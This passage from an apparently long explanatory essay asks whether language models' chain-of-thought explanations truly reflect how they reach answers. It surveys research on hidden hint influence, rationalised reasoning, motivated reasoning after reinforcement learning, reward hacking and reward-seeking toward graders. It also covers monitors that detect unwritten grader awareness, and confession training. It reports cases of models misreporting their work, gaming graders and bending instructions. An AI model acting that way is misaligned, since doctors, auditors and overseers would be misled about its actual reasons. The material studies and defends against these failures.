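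Auditing is more promising in some cases. The auditors who test the 60 freight invoices get 60 clear results within days and can look for what the 20 false charges have in common. Perhaps all of them came from carriers that had recently changed their bank details. The auditors can check that pattern on the next client without the system, and if it holds up, they can name it, teach it to trainees and cite it in a file that any experienced auditor would understand. They would learn much less from 60 correct invoices.

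## Do language models' stated reasons match how they reached their answers?

Experts may need years to learn a novel strategy well enough to explain it. A language model seems to make this unnecessary because it writes out its reasoning, or chain of thought, in words experts already use. Many researchers accept that text as an explanation. *CoT Is Not Explainability* (2025) looked at recent papers that used chain of thought and estimated that 16 of the 42 on medical AI treated it as a way to interpret the model.

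A doctor or an auditor could file a model's chain of thought as the system's reasons if it accurately explains how the model reached its answer. Careful reading can't settle whether it does, so researchers run experiments that compare the text with the model's behavior.

### Planting a hint

The best-known test checks whether a model's chain of thought mentions a hint that changed its answer. The researcher asks the model a multiple-choice question and records its answer, say B, then asks again with a hint added, such as a remark that a Stanford professor favors D. If the answer changes to D, the hint was probably the cause, and a faithful chain of thought should mention it.

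Miles Turpin and colleagues introduced this approach in 2023. They biased their prompts, for example by suggesting an answer or by putting the correct option in the same position in every worked example. The biases changed the models' answers, but the explanations didn't mention the biases.

In 2025, Chen and colleagues at Anthropic tested six kinds of hint on *reasoning models*, which developers train with RL to write long chains of thought. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) reports their main results. When a hint changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's chain of thought mentioned the hint only 25% of the time, and DeepSeek-R1's only 39%. Chains that left out the hint tended to be longer, so a reviewer can't assume that a long explanation is candid.

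Young then ran a similar test on 12 models whose developers publish their weights. Hints changed 10,276 answers, and the chain of thought acknowledged the hint in 69.7% of these cases. The rate ranged from 39.7% to 89.9% across models, and model size explained very little of the difference.

DeepSeek-R1 scored 74.8% here, almost double the earlier figure. Young suggests that more explicit hints, a different standard for acknowledgment, and updates to the model may explain the difference. A second way of scoring the same 10,276 cases gave an overall rate of 82.6% instead of 69.7%. A hospital therefore learns very little from a software company's claim that its model is "90% faithful" unless the company also describes the hints and how it scored the answers.

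The type of hint mattered a great deal:

| Hint | Acknowledged when it changed the answer |
|---|---|
| The model chose this answer in an earlier conversation | 35.5% |
| A Stanford professor believes this is the answer | 53.9% |
| The question's metadata contains the answer | 69.9% |
| The automatic grader expects this answer | 77.7% |
| Someone got the answer from a database without permission | 79.4% |

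The first two are the ones professionals are most likely to give by accident. An audit partner who writes "I think this contract is low-risk, do you agree?" is giving the model an expert's opinion. The reply may then include a page of argument that looks independent and never mentions the partner's view. If the partner puts that page in the file as a second opinion, an inspector will think two assessments agreed when there was only one.

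Using a rougher keyword search, Young also found that about 87.5% of the chains of thought mentioned the hint, but only about 28.6% of the final answers did. For one model, GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93% and 0%. A doctor who pastes only the final answer into a patient's notes would usually leave out any mention of the hint. Some companies show users only a summary of the chain of thought, so the doctor may be unable to file the original.

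Zaman and Srivastava (2025) argue in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* that an explanation that leaves out a hint may be incomplete rather than unfaithful, since no short text could list everything that affected a model. They had three small models each answer the same hinted questions many times. One model had nearly a 90% chance of mentioning the professor hint at least once in 16 attempts, while the other two stayed below 50%. Extra attempts made little difference when the hint was in the metadata.

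They also found that a hint could affect the answer partly through a chain of thought that never mentioned it, so the text itself influenced the answer. This is a good reason not to dismiss such texts as fabrications. The finding is less useful for professional records, because a file normally contains one chain of thought, not 16, and a reader needs to know what changed the answer.

The test can expose only influences that researchers think to plant. It may also overstate how often models acknowledge hints if the hints are harmful. Young cites a study by Cornish and Rogers in which DeepSeek-R1 solved 445 logic puzzles and acknowledged 94.6% of harmful hints but fewer than 2% of helpful ones. A professional would want to know about both, since a conclusion that rests on a colleague's correct answer isn't an independent check.

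### Cutting or changing the reasoning

Another way to test a chain of thought is to alter it and see whether the answer changes. In *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023) cut the text short, inserted a mistake, reworded it, or replaced it with rows of dots.

One of their questions asks what share of a population owns at least four televisions if 30% own a television and 24% of those owners have at least four. The model multiplied the two figures and correctly chose 7.2%. When the researchers changed 24% to 20% partway through its reasoning, the model calculated 6% and chose a wrong option, so its answer clearly depended on the written reasoning.

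The results varied widely by task. On algebra problems, writing out the full chain of thought changed the model's answer more than 60% of the time. On three sets of school science questions, it did so less than 10% of the time. The model got 96% of the easiest science questions right without writing any reasoning, so the reasoning it wrote for them probably justified an answer it had already reached. Lanham and colleagues point out that reasoning written after the conclusion can still be true. But there is little reason to expect it to be, since it has no effect on the answer.

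Rewording the written reasoning made little difference to accuracy, so the model wasn't relying on a code hidden in its choice of words. Replacing it with rows of dots didn't improve accuracy, which suggests that the model wasn't using the extra time for helpful calculations that it left out of the text. Larger models generally relied less on their written reasoning, probably because they could answer more questions without it.

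Li, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Of Chains and Gains*, used a more drastic version on models that rate picture quality, replacing the reasoning about one picture with reasoning about another. The swap reduced the correlation between one model's scores and human ratings from 0.60 to 0.05. After the model was trained further with RL, the swap barely affected its scores.

Even if an answer depends on the model's written reasoning, that reasoning may leave something out. *Mapping Faithful Reasoning in Language Models* (2025) notes that tests for this dependence don't show that the model used only its written reasoning, or that it wrote down every relevant step. *Unfaithful chain of thought as nudged reasoning* describes how an influence can stay hidden. At many points in a chain of thought, several next steps would be reasonable, and a hint can make one of them more likely each time.

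Suppose a model is deciding whether to recommend the container fund to Daniel, the retired teacher, and the prompt mentions that the adviser's firm earns a commission on it. After each sentence, the model could write next about the fund's steady returns or about how hard the fund is to sell. If the commission makes it slightly more likely to choose the returns each time, it could write a page of true sentences that lead logically to a recommendation. Deleting the page would change the answer, so the reasoning would pass the test. But the page wouldn't mention the commission, and a reader checking its logic would find no error.

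### Asking the question the other way around

An explanation should also help a reader predict the model's output in other cases. If a model's stated reason for a recommendation is Helen's abnormal liver test, rerunning the model with a normal result should change the recommendation.

In *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in the Wild Is Not Always Faithful*, Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues (2025) applied this idea without planting hints. They wrote 4,834 pairs of questions such as "Is X larger than Y?" and "Is Y larger than X?", where one answer has to be yes and the other no. They asked each of 15 models every question ten times and looked for pairs where a model kept giving the same answer to both.

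In one pair of questions, Gemini 2.5 Flash was asked whether the Ajay River, in India, is south of Salar de Arizaro, a salt flat in Argentina. It answered no in 198 of 200 attempts, and in the printed example it correctly reasoned that India is in the Northern Hemisphere. When asked whether the salt flat is south of the river, it also answered no in 126 of 200 attempts, and in the printed example it reasoned that "south of" has no meaningful sense for places on different continents. A busy reader who saw only one of the questions might accept the reasoning given for it.

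The models contradicted themselves in this way on anywhere from 0.04% of pairs, for Claude 3.7 Sonnet with a limit on the length of its chain of thought, to 13%, for GPT-4o-mini. Some models changed their facts to suit the answer, for instance by giving the same film two release dates. Others kept the same facts but switched arguments.

Arcuschin and colleagues think the models often lean toward yes or no on some types of question and then produce reasons for that answer. They found traces of this preference in a model's internal activity before it began to reason. But they can't rule out that different wording sometimes leads a model to recall different facts, which would explain some of the contradictions even if the models' stated reasons were their real ones.

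These models are from 2024 and 2025, and the lower rates are reassuring. But the method was deliberately strict and counted a pair only if the model's accuracy on the two questions differed by at least 50 percentage points. It also works only on questions with a definite answer. The researchers warn that false reasoning is harder to detect in matters of judgment, where several arguments may be valid, and most decisions that professionals have to document are matters of judgment.

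Still, Daniel's adviser could easily use the method by asking in one conversation whether the container fund is riskier for Daniel than his bonds, and in another whether the bonds are riskier than the fund. If the model answers yes to both, neither explanation belongs in his file as a reason. Consistent answers would be weaker evidence for the explanations, because a model can be consistent for a bad reason, such as always favoring investments with steady prices.

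### Correct answers with bad reasons

A correct answer doesn't show that the reasoning was sound. Arcuschin and colleagues also tested six models on 215 problems from the Putnam, a very difficult mathematics competition for university students, and examined only the correct answers.

One problem asks for which positive whole numbers n the equation 2aⁿ + 3bⁿ = 4cⁿ has a solution in positive whole numbers. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, without extended reasoning, found a solution for n = 1. It then tried one set of numbers for n = 2, which didn't work, and wrote that "careful examination of the constraints" had shown there were no solutions for any n from 2 upward. The final answer, n = 1, was correct, but the text contained no such examination.

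When the researchers showed the same model this step in a separate conversation and asked whether it was obviously invalid, the model answered yes. Reasoning models took such shortcuts less often than ordinary ones. When the researchers reran the problems on which they had confirmed a shortcut, a new one appeared 65% of the time, so these weren't occasional slips.

The sentence about careful examination resembles the notes in which emergency doctors recorded ear examinations that observers hadn't seen them do. Both records describe work that would justify the conclusion. The conclusion may well be right, in which case a reviewer who checks only the conclusion will approve the record.

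Arcuschin and colleagues conclude that a chain of thought is often better for spotting unreliable answers than for certifying good ones. For a professional reviewer, an obvious gap in the reasoning is a good reason to reject or investigate an answer, but the absence of a gap isn't enough to accept it.

### How a model adds 36 and 59

In the experiments described so far, researchers inferred a model's reasons from its behavior. Researchers can also examine its internal activity, though this takes great effort. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) describes how the company identified patterns of activity inside Claude 3.5 Haiku that correspond to particular concepts and followed how each pattern influenced the next.

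When the model added 36 and 59, it did two calculations at once. One estimated the total at about 92. The other worked out only the last digit, which is 5 because 6 + 9 = 15. The number nearest 92 that ends in 5 is 95, which is correct.

The researchers then asked the model how it had got the answer. It replied that it had added 6 and 9 to get 15, carried the 1, and added the tens. This is the method taught in school, but the tracing showed that the model had used a different one. Anthropic suggests that the model learned to explain arithmetic from explanations people had written, but had to develop its own way of calculating.

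Other models also seem to add in unfamiliar ways. In *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, Kantamneni and Tegmark found that three medium-sized models represent numbers as points along a helix, a shape like a coiled spring. They propose that the models add by a procedure resembling the movement of clock hands.

Claude's explanation is a simple example of an unfamiliar process reported in recognized terms. The schoolbook method proves that the answer is 95, which makes it excellent grounds for the answer, and an accountant who wrote it in the margin would satisfy any reviewer. But Claude did not reach the answer that way, so presenting the method as its reasoning was a rationalization, even though every step of the arithmetic was correct.

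This hardly matters for addition, because anyone can check the sum, but it would matter more if the model made a mistake. Suppose its rough estimate had been 88 instead of 92. The model would then answer 85, the nearest number ending in 5, which is also what a child gets by forgetting to carry the 1. A reviewer who believed the model's explanation would diagnose a missed carry and look for other sums that involve carrying, when the real problem was a poor estimate.

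Unlike the schoolbook method, a familiar explanation for Helen's rotation, such as that alternating drugs limits side effects, wouldn't guarantee that the answer is right. It would also hide whatever was new in the model's approach, which other doctors would most want to examine.

Models sometimes describe their reasoning accurately. When Claude was asked for the square root of 0.64, tracing showed that it followed the steps it wrote down. When asked for the cosine of a large number, it sometimes reported a calculation that didn't appear in the tracing. If the researchers suggested an answer, it could work backward to find steps that led to it.

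In a more encouraging example, a textbook medical case, the model's stated reason was one of the real reasons for its answer. Researchers described a woman who was 30 weeks pregnant, with high blood pressure, a headache and pain under her ribs, and asked which other symptom to check for. The model suggested visual disturbances and explained that her symptoms pointed to preeclampsia, a dangerous complication of pregnancy. Patterns inside the model associated with preeclampsia had become active before it answered. When the researchers suppressed them, the model instead suggested asking about loss of appetite, which fits gallbladder trouble.

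Tracing can't yet provide such evidence for files of ordinary length. Anthropic says that its method captures only a fraction of the model's computation, even for short prompts, and that people need a few hours to understand the results for a prompt of a few dozen words. A patient's records can run to thousands of words.

A professional might hope that better instructions would get a more honest account from the model. Peng, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested one approach in *Measuring and Mitigating Post-Hoc Rationalization in Reverse Chain-of-Thought Generation*. They gave a model a question with a finished answer, had it write reasoning leading to that answer, and measured how much seeing the answer reduced the model's uncertainty about each next word. A large reduction means that the answer is strongly influencing the text.

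When Peng and colleagues told the model not to reveal the answer until the end, fewer words from the answer appeared in the reasoning, but the answer influenced the text even more. They compare this to telling people not to think about something, which forces them to keep it in mind. So a firm that asks a model to "write a neutral rationale without assuming the conclusion" may get a rationalization that is harder to recognize. Having the model first write an abstract outline, with steps such as "plan" and "infer", reduced the answer's influence, but the model still had access to the answer.

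### When the model needs its written reasoning

The most important reply to these results is that many of the tests were too easy. A person can multiply 7 by 8 without writing anything, so any working they write down may not show how they did it. Most people can't multiply two six-digit numbers in their heads, so their written working probably does. Emmons and colleagues argued similarly in 2025 that a language model's chain of thought can be a rationalization if the model has already computed the answer internally, but becomes informative when the model can't reach the answer without it.

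*CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite "Unfaithfulness"* (METR, 2025) provides strong evidence for this. METR, which evaluates advanced AI models, gave models mathematics problems they couldn't solve, along with clues to the answers. Simple clues stated the answer, while harder ones required some work, such as counting the letters in a phrase and adding 4,002. If a model then solved the problem, it must have used the clue.

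METR examined 21,272 attempts in which the models needed written reasoning to understand the clue, and found only three in which a model plausibly neither showed its steps nor mentioned the clue. The models often did not mention simple clues, as in Chen and colleagues' experiments.

This result uses a relaxed definition of faithfulness. In one METR example, a model writes that it saw in a dream that it should multiply 8 by 2, and then adds 7. This counts as faithful because the text shows the steps, even though it gives a false source for them. That may be fine for someone monitoring a model for dangerous plans, but an auditor needs to know where a figure came from, so a correct calculation with an invented source would be a serious defect in the file. Under the stricter definition, which requires the text to acknowledge the clue, the models weren't reliably faithful even when the clues were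 complex.

METR also had a second model read each chain of thought, without seeing the clue, and judge whether the first model had used one. The second model detected 99.3% of the cases and wrongly flagged 3.8% of the attempts that involved no clue. Even a detector this accurate would give a firm many false alarms if clue use were rare. If 10 answers in 1,000 relied on a clue, the detector would find nearly all of them and also wrongly flag about 38 others.

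*Chain of Thought Monitoring Can Fail Even When CoT Is Necessary* (2026) shows where the argument from difficulty fails. Bürger, Komorowski and colleagues asked models to diagnose thyroid disease from patients' symptoms, laboratory results and personal details. They counted written reasoning as necessary if the model had less than a 1% chance of giving the correct diagnosis without it. Then they removed one detail, such as the patient's sex, and measured how often the model still got the diagnosis right.

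Suppose a model diagnoses a patient correctly in 50 of 100 attempts when the record gives her sex, and in 40 of 100 when it doesn't. Then at least 10 of the 50 correct answers, or 20%, probably depended on that detail:

minimum share influenced = (rate with the detail − rate without it) ÷ rate with the detail

In the experiment, the patient's sex influenced at least 19% of the correct diagnoses for which the model needed written reasoning, and another clinical detail influenced at least 24%. The chains of thought almost never mentioned either influence.

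Bürger and colleagues explain how a model can need its chain of thought to reach an answer without needing it for every factor the answer depends on. A model making a diagnosis might need written reasoning to convert laboratory results into familiar units, but then take the patient's age into account in a single internal step. They expect the chain of thought to become informative about a factor when the model has to spend many consecutive steps on that factor.

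The model may have been right to consider the patient's sex, since thyroid disease is much more common in women. The doctor's notes would probably record that the patient was a woman. But a colleague who read the model's reasoning wouldn't know that her sex had changed the diagnosis, and so wouldn't think to ask whether it deserved that much weight. The method compares many attempts and can't identify which answers were affected, so a doctor with one patient and one chain of thought can't tell whether it is among the 19%.

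The reply from difficulty is therefore partly right. If a language model needs pages of planning to work out a novel treatment schedule, those pages probably show much of the plan, but they may still leave out the single fact that made the model prefer that schedule to the usual one.

### Training models to report what influenced them

Developers might be able to train models to give better explanations. Arcuschin and colleagues summarize several attempts. In 2025, Turpin and colleagues trained models to acknowledge influences on their answers, which reduced undetected unfaithfulness from 88% to 6%. Hase and Potts (2026) trained models with reversed questions, like the ones about the river and the salt flat, and this raised the accuracy of monitoring the models from their explanations by 35 percentage points.

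These improvements are large, but the training requires someone to have already identified the influences. Zaman and Srivastava worry that developers who train for such tests will get models that are good at mentioning hints but don't describe what decided the answer. A model that has learned to write "the user suggested this" might still not mention that the patient's sex influenced its answer.

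A more ambitious approach is to train models to describe their own computations. *Self-Interpretability* (Plunkett et al., 2025) trained language models to choose between options such as apartments or loans, using example choices based on randomly chosen weights for features such as natural light and quiet surroundings. The models learned these weights from the examples and could then report them fairly accurately. Further training improved the reports, even for decisions it hadn't covered. The stockbrokers who misjudged how heavily they relied on each indicator had no such training, and nobody could have told them the correct weights.

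In *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, Belinda Li and colleagues (2025) trained models to describe their own internal workings, using measurements of their internal activity as the correct answers. The trained models could describe some aspects of these workings in new cases, generally better than a different model trained to describe them. This suggests that a model can have some access to its own computations, so its explanations needn't always imitate human ones.

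Both approaches need correct answers to train the model on. Plunkett and colleagues had them because they chose the weights themselves, and Li and colleagues had them because they studied properties that existing tools can measure. If an RL-trained model proposed Helen's rotation, nobody would have chosen its weights, and current tools might capture only part of its computation. Her doctor could still ask a model trained in one of these ways which facts mattered most, and get a more useful answer than a model without that training would give. An engineer would then have to change those facts, one at a time, to check whether the answer was true.

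## Does reinforcement learning make the stated reasons less true?

Developers mostly use RL to get more correct answers, or answers that a person or another model rates highly, and seldom to make a model's explanations accurate. If the reward depends only on the answer, the text before it can take any form that doesn't make the answer worse. If a grader also scores the text, training favors whatever the grader likes, whether or not it is true.

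### Rewarding only the answer

DeepSeek trained R1-Zero, an early version of DeepSeek-R1, with a reward that did not depend on the content of its reasoning. Developers usually start by training a model on examples of human reasoning. *DeepSeek-R1* explains that the company skipped this step because it suspected that human reasoning patterns would keep the model from finding better ones.

During training, R1-Zero wrote 16 answers to each question. The training method compared each answer's reward, r, with the rest of its group:

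advantage = (r − average reward in the group) ÷ standard deviation of the rewards in the group

Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and answers with a negative advantage less likely. Suppose 4 of the 16 answers are correct and score 1, and the rest score 0. The average is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so each correct answer has an advantage of about +1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58. If a correct answer contains a false step followed by a lucky guess, it still gets +1.73, and training makes the false step slightly more likely along with the rest of that answer.

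Reinforcement learning over thousands of questions should make false steps that lead to wrong answers rare. But it doesn't penalize false statements that leave the answer unchanged. If a model reproduces a memorized solution and writes that it worked the solution out, it gets the same reward as if it had written that the solution was memorized.

During training, R1-Zero's accuracy on AIME, a difficult American mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. Its reasoning also grew longer, and words such as "wait", "mistake" and "verify" became five to seven times as common. These words make the text read like a careful person's notes. Some of the checking was probably real, since accuracy improved so much, but a word count can't show how much of it was.

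The reasoning was also hard to read and sometimes mixed English and Chinese. It could still be accurate, as a bilingual accountant's private notes in two languages might be. But it would make a poor record, because an auditor's file has to be clear to another auditor who didn't work on the audit.

### A reward for readable text

For the finished R1 model, DeepSeek first trained on thousands of examples of conversational, human-like reasoning. It then added a language-consistency reward during RL:

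reward = words in the intended language ÷ all words in the chain of thought

DeepSeek used a reward that measures the share of words in a chain of thought that are in the intended language. If that language was English, a 200-word chain of thought with 150 English words would score 0.75. DeepSeek tested the reward on a smaller model, which increasingly mixed languages as training continued without it. The reward kept the language consistent and mathematics scores about the same, but coding scores fell slightly. DeepSeek used the reward anyway because people prefer text they can read.

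This reward improves readability, which helps a reviewer find mistakes, but it has no effect on honesty. "Her liver test was normal" would get a perfect score even if the test was abnormal or the model never looked at it. A doctor may find R1's reasoning clearer than R1-Zero's because DeepSeek trained it to be clearer, but that isn't evidence that the reasoning is more honest.

DeepSeek had more trouble with a reward for helpfulness, which came from a second model trained to predict which of two responses a judge would prefer. This model scored only the final summary, because DeepSeek wanted to interfere as little as possible with the reasoning. Even so, in one training run the reward kept rising while performance on programming problems fell. This is *reward hacking*, in which a model earns a high score without doing what its developers intended. DeepSeek therefore used preference-based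 rewards only in the last 400 of the 1,700 steps in its final stage of RL.

### A model that bends its instructions

A model's reasoning can be clear and still be used to support a conclusion the model was going to reach anyway. In *The Ends Justify the Thoughts*, Howe and Carroll (2025) studied what happens when a model learns a habit through RL and is then told to do the opposite.

The researchers trained Llama 3 8B Instruct, a small model from Meta, in five settings. In one, they rewarded it for complying with harmful requests. Two others offered a choice between a safe option with a middling result and a gamble that might turn out better or worse. The researchers rewarded the safe option in one and the gamble in the other. The last two offered a choice between a benefit now and a larger one later, and again the researchers rewarded a different choice in each. Each setting had 230 to 238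 training examples. The model wrote 16 responses to every example, learned from the best and worst, and went through the whole set ten times.

The researchers then gave the model new examples and a "constitution", a list of principles that contradicted its training. For instance, a model that habitually chose immediate benefits might receive principles that favored the long term. In the main version of the test, the model had to write its judgment of the right answer, work through the principles one by one, and then give its final answer.

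In all five settings, the model followed the principles less as training went on, and increasingly distorted them to fit its habit. In one case, the principles required choosing the greatest long-term benefit, but the model recommended the immediate benefit. It argued that this was the "helpful" choice and downplayed the value of waiting, writing, "I may not even need it in a year."

Howe and Carroll call this *motivated reasoning*, a term from psychology for reasoning toward a conclusion one already wants. To measure it, they had a larger model, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, read the principles, the request and the reasoning, and score each case from 1 (fully genuine) to 5 (fully motivated). One of the researchers also scored 50 cases by hand. The two scores matched exactly in 27 cases and were within one point of each other in 46. In one case, one score was 1 and the other was 5.

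When Howe and Carroll reduced the scale to two categories, Cohen's kappa was 0.80 or 0.86, depending on where they divided the scale. Kappa measures agreement corrected for chance, and 1 is perfect agreement. These values indicate good agreement, but all 50 cases came from a single round of training in one setting, and the human rater helped design the study. An outside rater might distinguish weak arguments from motivated ones differently.

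Small automated reviewers can also fall for such reasoning and approve answers that they would have rejected without it.

Howe and Carroll distinguish motivated reasoning from unfaithful reasoning. A model may accurately write down the steps that led to its answer even when those steps are slanted. Suppose Daniel's advisory firm adopts a policy that retired clients must be able to get at their savings quickly. Its model, which earned rewards in training whenever a client accepted its advice, recommends the container fund. It writes that the fund satisfies the policy because Daniel may ask for his money back every three months. The model may have used that step to reach its recommendation, so a test that deletes or changes the step could find the explanation faithful, even though the step relies on a bad reading of the policy.

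A firm could test for this by giving the model the opposite policy, such as one that tells retired clients to lock up their savings. If the model recommends the same fund and finds support for it in the new policy, neither version determines its advice. The adviser then shouldn't cite the policy as the system's reason, though the policy may still be a good standard for judging the fund.

The study has several limits. Llama 3 8B is small by current standards, and the researchers ran each experiment once. They also created the conflict deliberately, whereas a developer is unlikely to train a model entirely on behavior the developer later forbids. Howe and Carroll don't know what would happen if only 5% of the training examples were bad. The choices also didn't require written reasoning, and a model that needs its reasoning to reach an answer may be less able to slant it.

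Making the model state its preferred answer first may also have encouraged it to defend that answer. When Howe and Carroll left this step out, the model followed the principles more often, but in most settings it still followed them less as training continued. A firm that wants a model to apply its policy should probably leave the step out too, but shouldn't expect that to solve the problem.

### Rewarding approval

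In Howe and Carroll's experiment, the reward favored behavior that the model's later instructions prohibited. An ordinary reward for approval can also cause problems, because people sometimes approve of wrong answers.

In 2024, Jiaxin Wen and colleagues tested the usual method of training models on human preferences. They gave people three to ten minutes to judge whether a model's answers were right. Training made the answers more convincing but no more accurate, although nobody had tried to make the models misleading. The share of wrong answers that people accepted rose by 24 percentage points on questions about long passages and 18 points on programming tasks. The models were much weaker than today's, but a doctor or auditor reviewing an AI-written rationale may also have ten minutes or less.

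A more capable model might learn to aim for approval directly. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, looked for this in versions of OpenAI's o3 that came from different points in one RL run and had received no safety training. This behavior is hard to detect because the *grader*, the automated process that scores the model's work, usually rewards what the developers intend. A model that aims for the grader's approval therefore usually behaves just like one that does what its developers intend.

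To separate the two, the researchers trained two copies of each version on thousands of invented documents, such as memos and news articles. One copy learned that the grader rewards finishing a task while OpenAI's leadership prefers honesty, and the other learned the reverse. Both were then given a coding task they could complete only by breaking a promise to a supervisor.

| Version of o3 | Broke the promise if the grader rewards finishing | Broke the promise if the grader rewards honesty | Difference |
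|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier in training | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Later in training | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The later version was very honest when it had learned that the grader rewarded honesty. A bank that tested such a model under those conditions would get an excellent result but learn little about how the model behaves when it expects credit for finishing.

Højmark and colleagues also used harmless style choices, such as single or double quotation marks in code. Across 14 coding tests, the model's tendency to side with the grader generally grew during training. When the documents described a conflict between two other authorities, such as users and OpenAI's leadership, the model's preference changed comparatively little.

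The later version often wrote in its chain of thought that it was choosing what the grader wanted, so its stated reasons weren't always false. But models can also take graders into account without writing about them. Højmark and colleagues cite Anthropic's findings on Claude Opus 4.8, in which a monitor of the model's internal activity detected signs of grader awareness in about 5% of sampled training episodes, though neither the prompt nor the model's text mentioned grading. In Claude Fable 5, such unwritten reasoning increased during training. This is probably the most direct evidence that RL can widen the gap between what a model considers and what it writes.

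This effect doesn't appear in every model. vigji (2026), in *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, tried to repeat the experiment on Olmo 3, an open model whose developers have published versions from before and after RL, and didn't find it. Højmark and colleagues limit their claims to the kinds of coding task they tested. The amount and type of RL probably matter, so a firm can't assume that a result for one company's model applies to another's.

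### Why a habit can spread when nobody rewards it

A grader doesn't have to reward a habit for the habit to become more common, as long as it tends to accompany things the grader does reward. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) analyzes this with the Price equation, which biologists use to describe natural selection. In its simplest form:

change in how common a trait is = covariance of the trait with the reward ÷ average reward

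Suppose a hospital trains a model to write treatment notes. Five of the model's ten drafts sound certain and five admit doubt. The grader accepts four of the certain drafts but only two of the doubtful ones. If the next batch had the same proportions as the accepted drafts, the share that sound certain would rise from 50% to 67% (four out of six). The equation gives the same increase (0.1 ÷ 0.6, or about 17 percentage points). This could happen even if the hospital's instructions to the grader never mentioned certainty. Perhaps the certain drafts were shorter, and the grader favored short notes.

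Real training takes smaller steps in the same direction. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* simulated a simple policy with 512 prompts and 16 possible actions for each. The actions had a trait that was correlated with their quality but had no effect on the reward. The trait became more common when the correlation was positive and less common when it was negative.

In Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), Teun van der Weij and colleagues proposed a broader framework for separately measuring the training pressures that make a trait more or less common, so that developers can find out which one to change. The framework predicts that, for the same amount of computing, more varied training favors strategies that work across many tasks, such as seeking reward. *Physics of RL* reaches a similar conclusion with a toy mathematical model. The intuition is that guessing what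 the grader will reward helps with every graded task, while knowing about liver tests helps only with medical ones.

That prediction is awkward for companies that train one model for medicine, law and accounting together. Tasks in these fields have little in common except that their results are scored.

### What would a reward for good documentation teach?

A developer could try to solve the problem by rewarding good records. It might write a *rubric*, a checklist with points for each quality of a good rationale, and have another model grade thousands of notes against it. For Helen's rotation, the rubric might look like this:

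| The rubric gives a point if the note... | What the grader sees | What the grader would have to check |
|---|---|---|
| considers alternatives | a comparison with a standard drug | whether the comparison could have changed the choice |
| cites evidence | a reference to a trial | whether the trial supports the statement |
| deals with contrary evidence | an objection and a reply | whether a stronger objection is missing |
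| describes the work done | "Reviewed a year of liver tests" | whether the system opened those tests |

A grader that sees only the note can award points only for what is in the second column. Training would then teach the model to write notes that look thorough, and doing the work would raise the score only if it made the notes look better. Audit rules require the file to include information that contradicts the conclusion, but this rubric would reward a weak objection with a neat reply as much as a serious objection.

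Occasional checks help less than one might expect. Suppose the model earns 1 point for stating that it reviewed the liver tests, the grader verifies one such statement in ten, and a false one costs P points. If the model hasn't reviewed the tests, the false statement earns an average of

0.9 × 1 − 0.1 × P

while leaving it out earns nothing. The false statement pays unless P is greater than 9. A developer who simply withholds the point when the grader catches a false statement has set P at 0. Doctors face a similar incentive when their pay depends on what they document.

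Rosu and Wang (2026) found this problem in practice in an experiment on a different kind of audit. In *Training Alignment Auditors via Reinforcement Learning*, they trained a language model to investigate other models for hidden bad behavior. They first scored each investigation on its own, either by how concerning the results seemed or by whether the model had found a behavior the researchers had planted. With either reward, the model learned to manufacture alarming findings or describe conclusions it hadn't established.

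The researchers then had a judge compare two investigations of the same target and reward the better one. This worked more reliably, but they also had to include targets with nothing wrong, because otherwise the model raised too many false alarms. The best version scored 99.6 for avoiding false alarms and 72.7 for audit quality, compared with an audit quality score of 68.0 for Claude Opus 4.6, a larger model. So RL can train a model to write good investigative reports, but these researchers knew what they had planted and could recognize an invented finding. An audit firm that trains a model on real companies often won't know which frauds the model missed.

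A better rubric for Helen's notes would have the grader check the third column against the system's activity log and the cited trials. The model could then earn the points most easily by doing the work. This would improve the grounds in the note, but the note still might not explain why the system proposed the rotation.

### Training for answers that others can check

Another approach is to reward a model for making its work easy to check. In 2024, Jan Hendrik Kirchner and colleagues at OpenAI found that training a model only for correct answers to school mathematics problems could make its solutions harder to follow. They then trained a small model to judge whether solutions were correct, and rewarded a larger model for correct solutions that the small model accepted. They also trained the larger model to produce wrong solutions that the small model would accept, so that the small model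 could learn from having accepted them.

As training went on, people with limited time became better at judging the helpful solutions, although the training tailored those solutions to a small model, not to people. The resulting model was somewhat less accurate than one trained only to be correct. DeepSeek's language reward caused a similar but smaller drop.

A solution that someone can check provides grounds, even if the larger model reached its answer in some other way. The method also shows that approval alone is an unsafe goal, because people got worse at judging wrong solutions written by a model trained to make them convincing. The training requires problems with known answers. Nobody knows whether the rotation is the right treatment for Helen, so a developer would have to train the model on other problems and hope that it would still write checkable arguments about her case.

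### Rewarding confessions

A developer can ask for a separate, honest account of an answer instead of trying to make the answer itself honest. In OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025), a model first answers the user and then, on request, writes a *confession*. The confession lists the instructions that the answer should have followed, assesses whether it followed each one, and describes any uncertainties or difficult judgments. A separate scorer rewards the confession only for honesty, and the confession doesn't affect the answer's reward, so the model can admit to bad behavior without losing the reward it gained from it.

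In one example, a user asked for a letter whose sentences alternated between 12 and 18 words. The model put a word count after each sentence, but some counts were wrong, including a 12 after a 20-word sentence. It also produced a confession that it had not met the requirement. The false counts are much like an auditor's tick beside an invoice that nobody checked, and a reviewer who found the confession in the file would know to recount.

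OpenAI trained a version of GPT-5 Thinking this way and tested it on tasks designed to provoke misbehavior. On average, the model broke an instruction and then failed to confess in 4.4% of cases. That seems to be a share of all cases, not only those with violations. A firm that wants to rely on confessions needs to know what share of violations the model fails to confess. That share would be 11% if the model broke instructions in 40% of cases (4.4 ÷ 40), and 44% if it broke them in 10%.

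OpenAI also trained a model with a weak scorer that was easy to fool. The model's answers scored higher as they got worse, but its confessions became more accurate, even though the same scorer judged them. OpenAI suggests that an honest account backed by evidence is usually easier to produce than a consistent false one.

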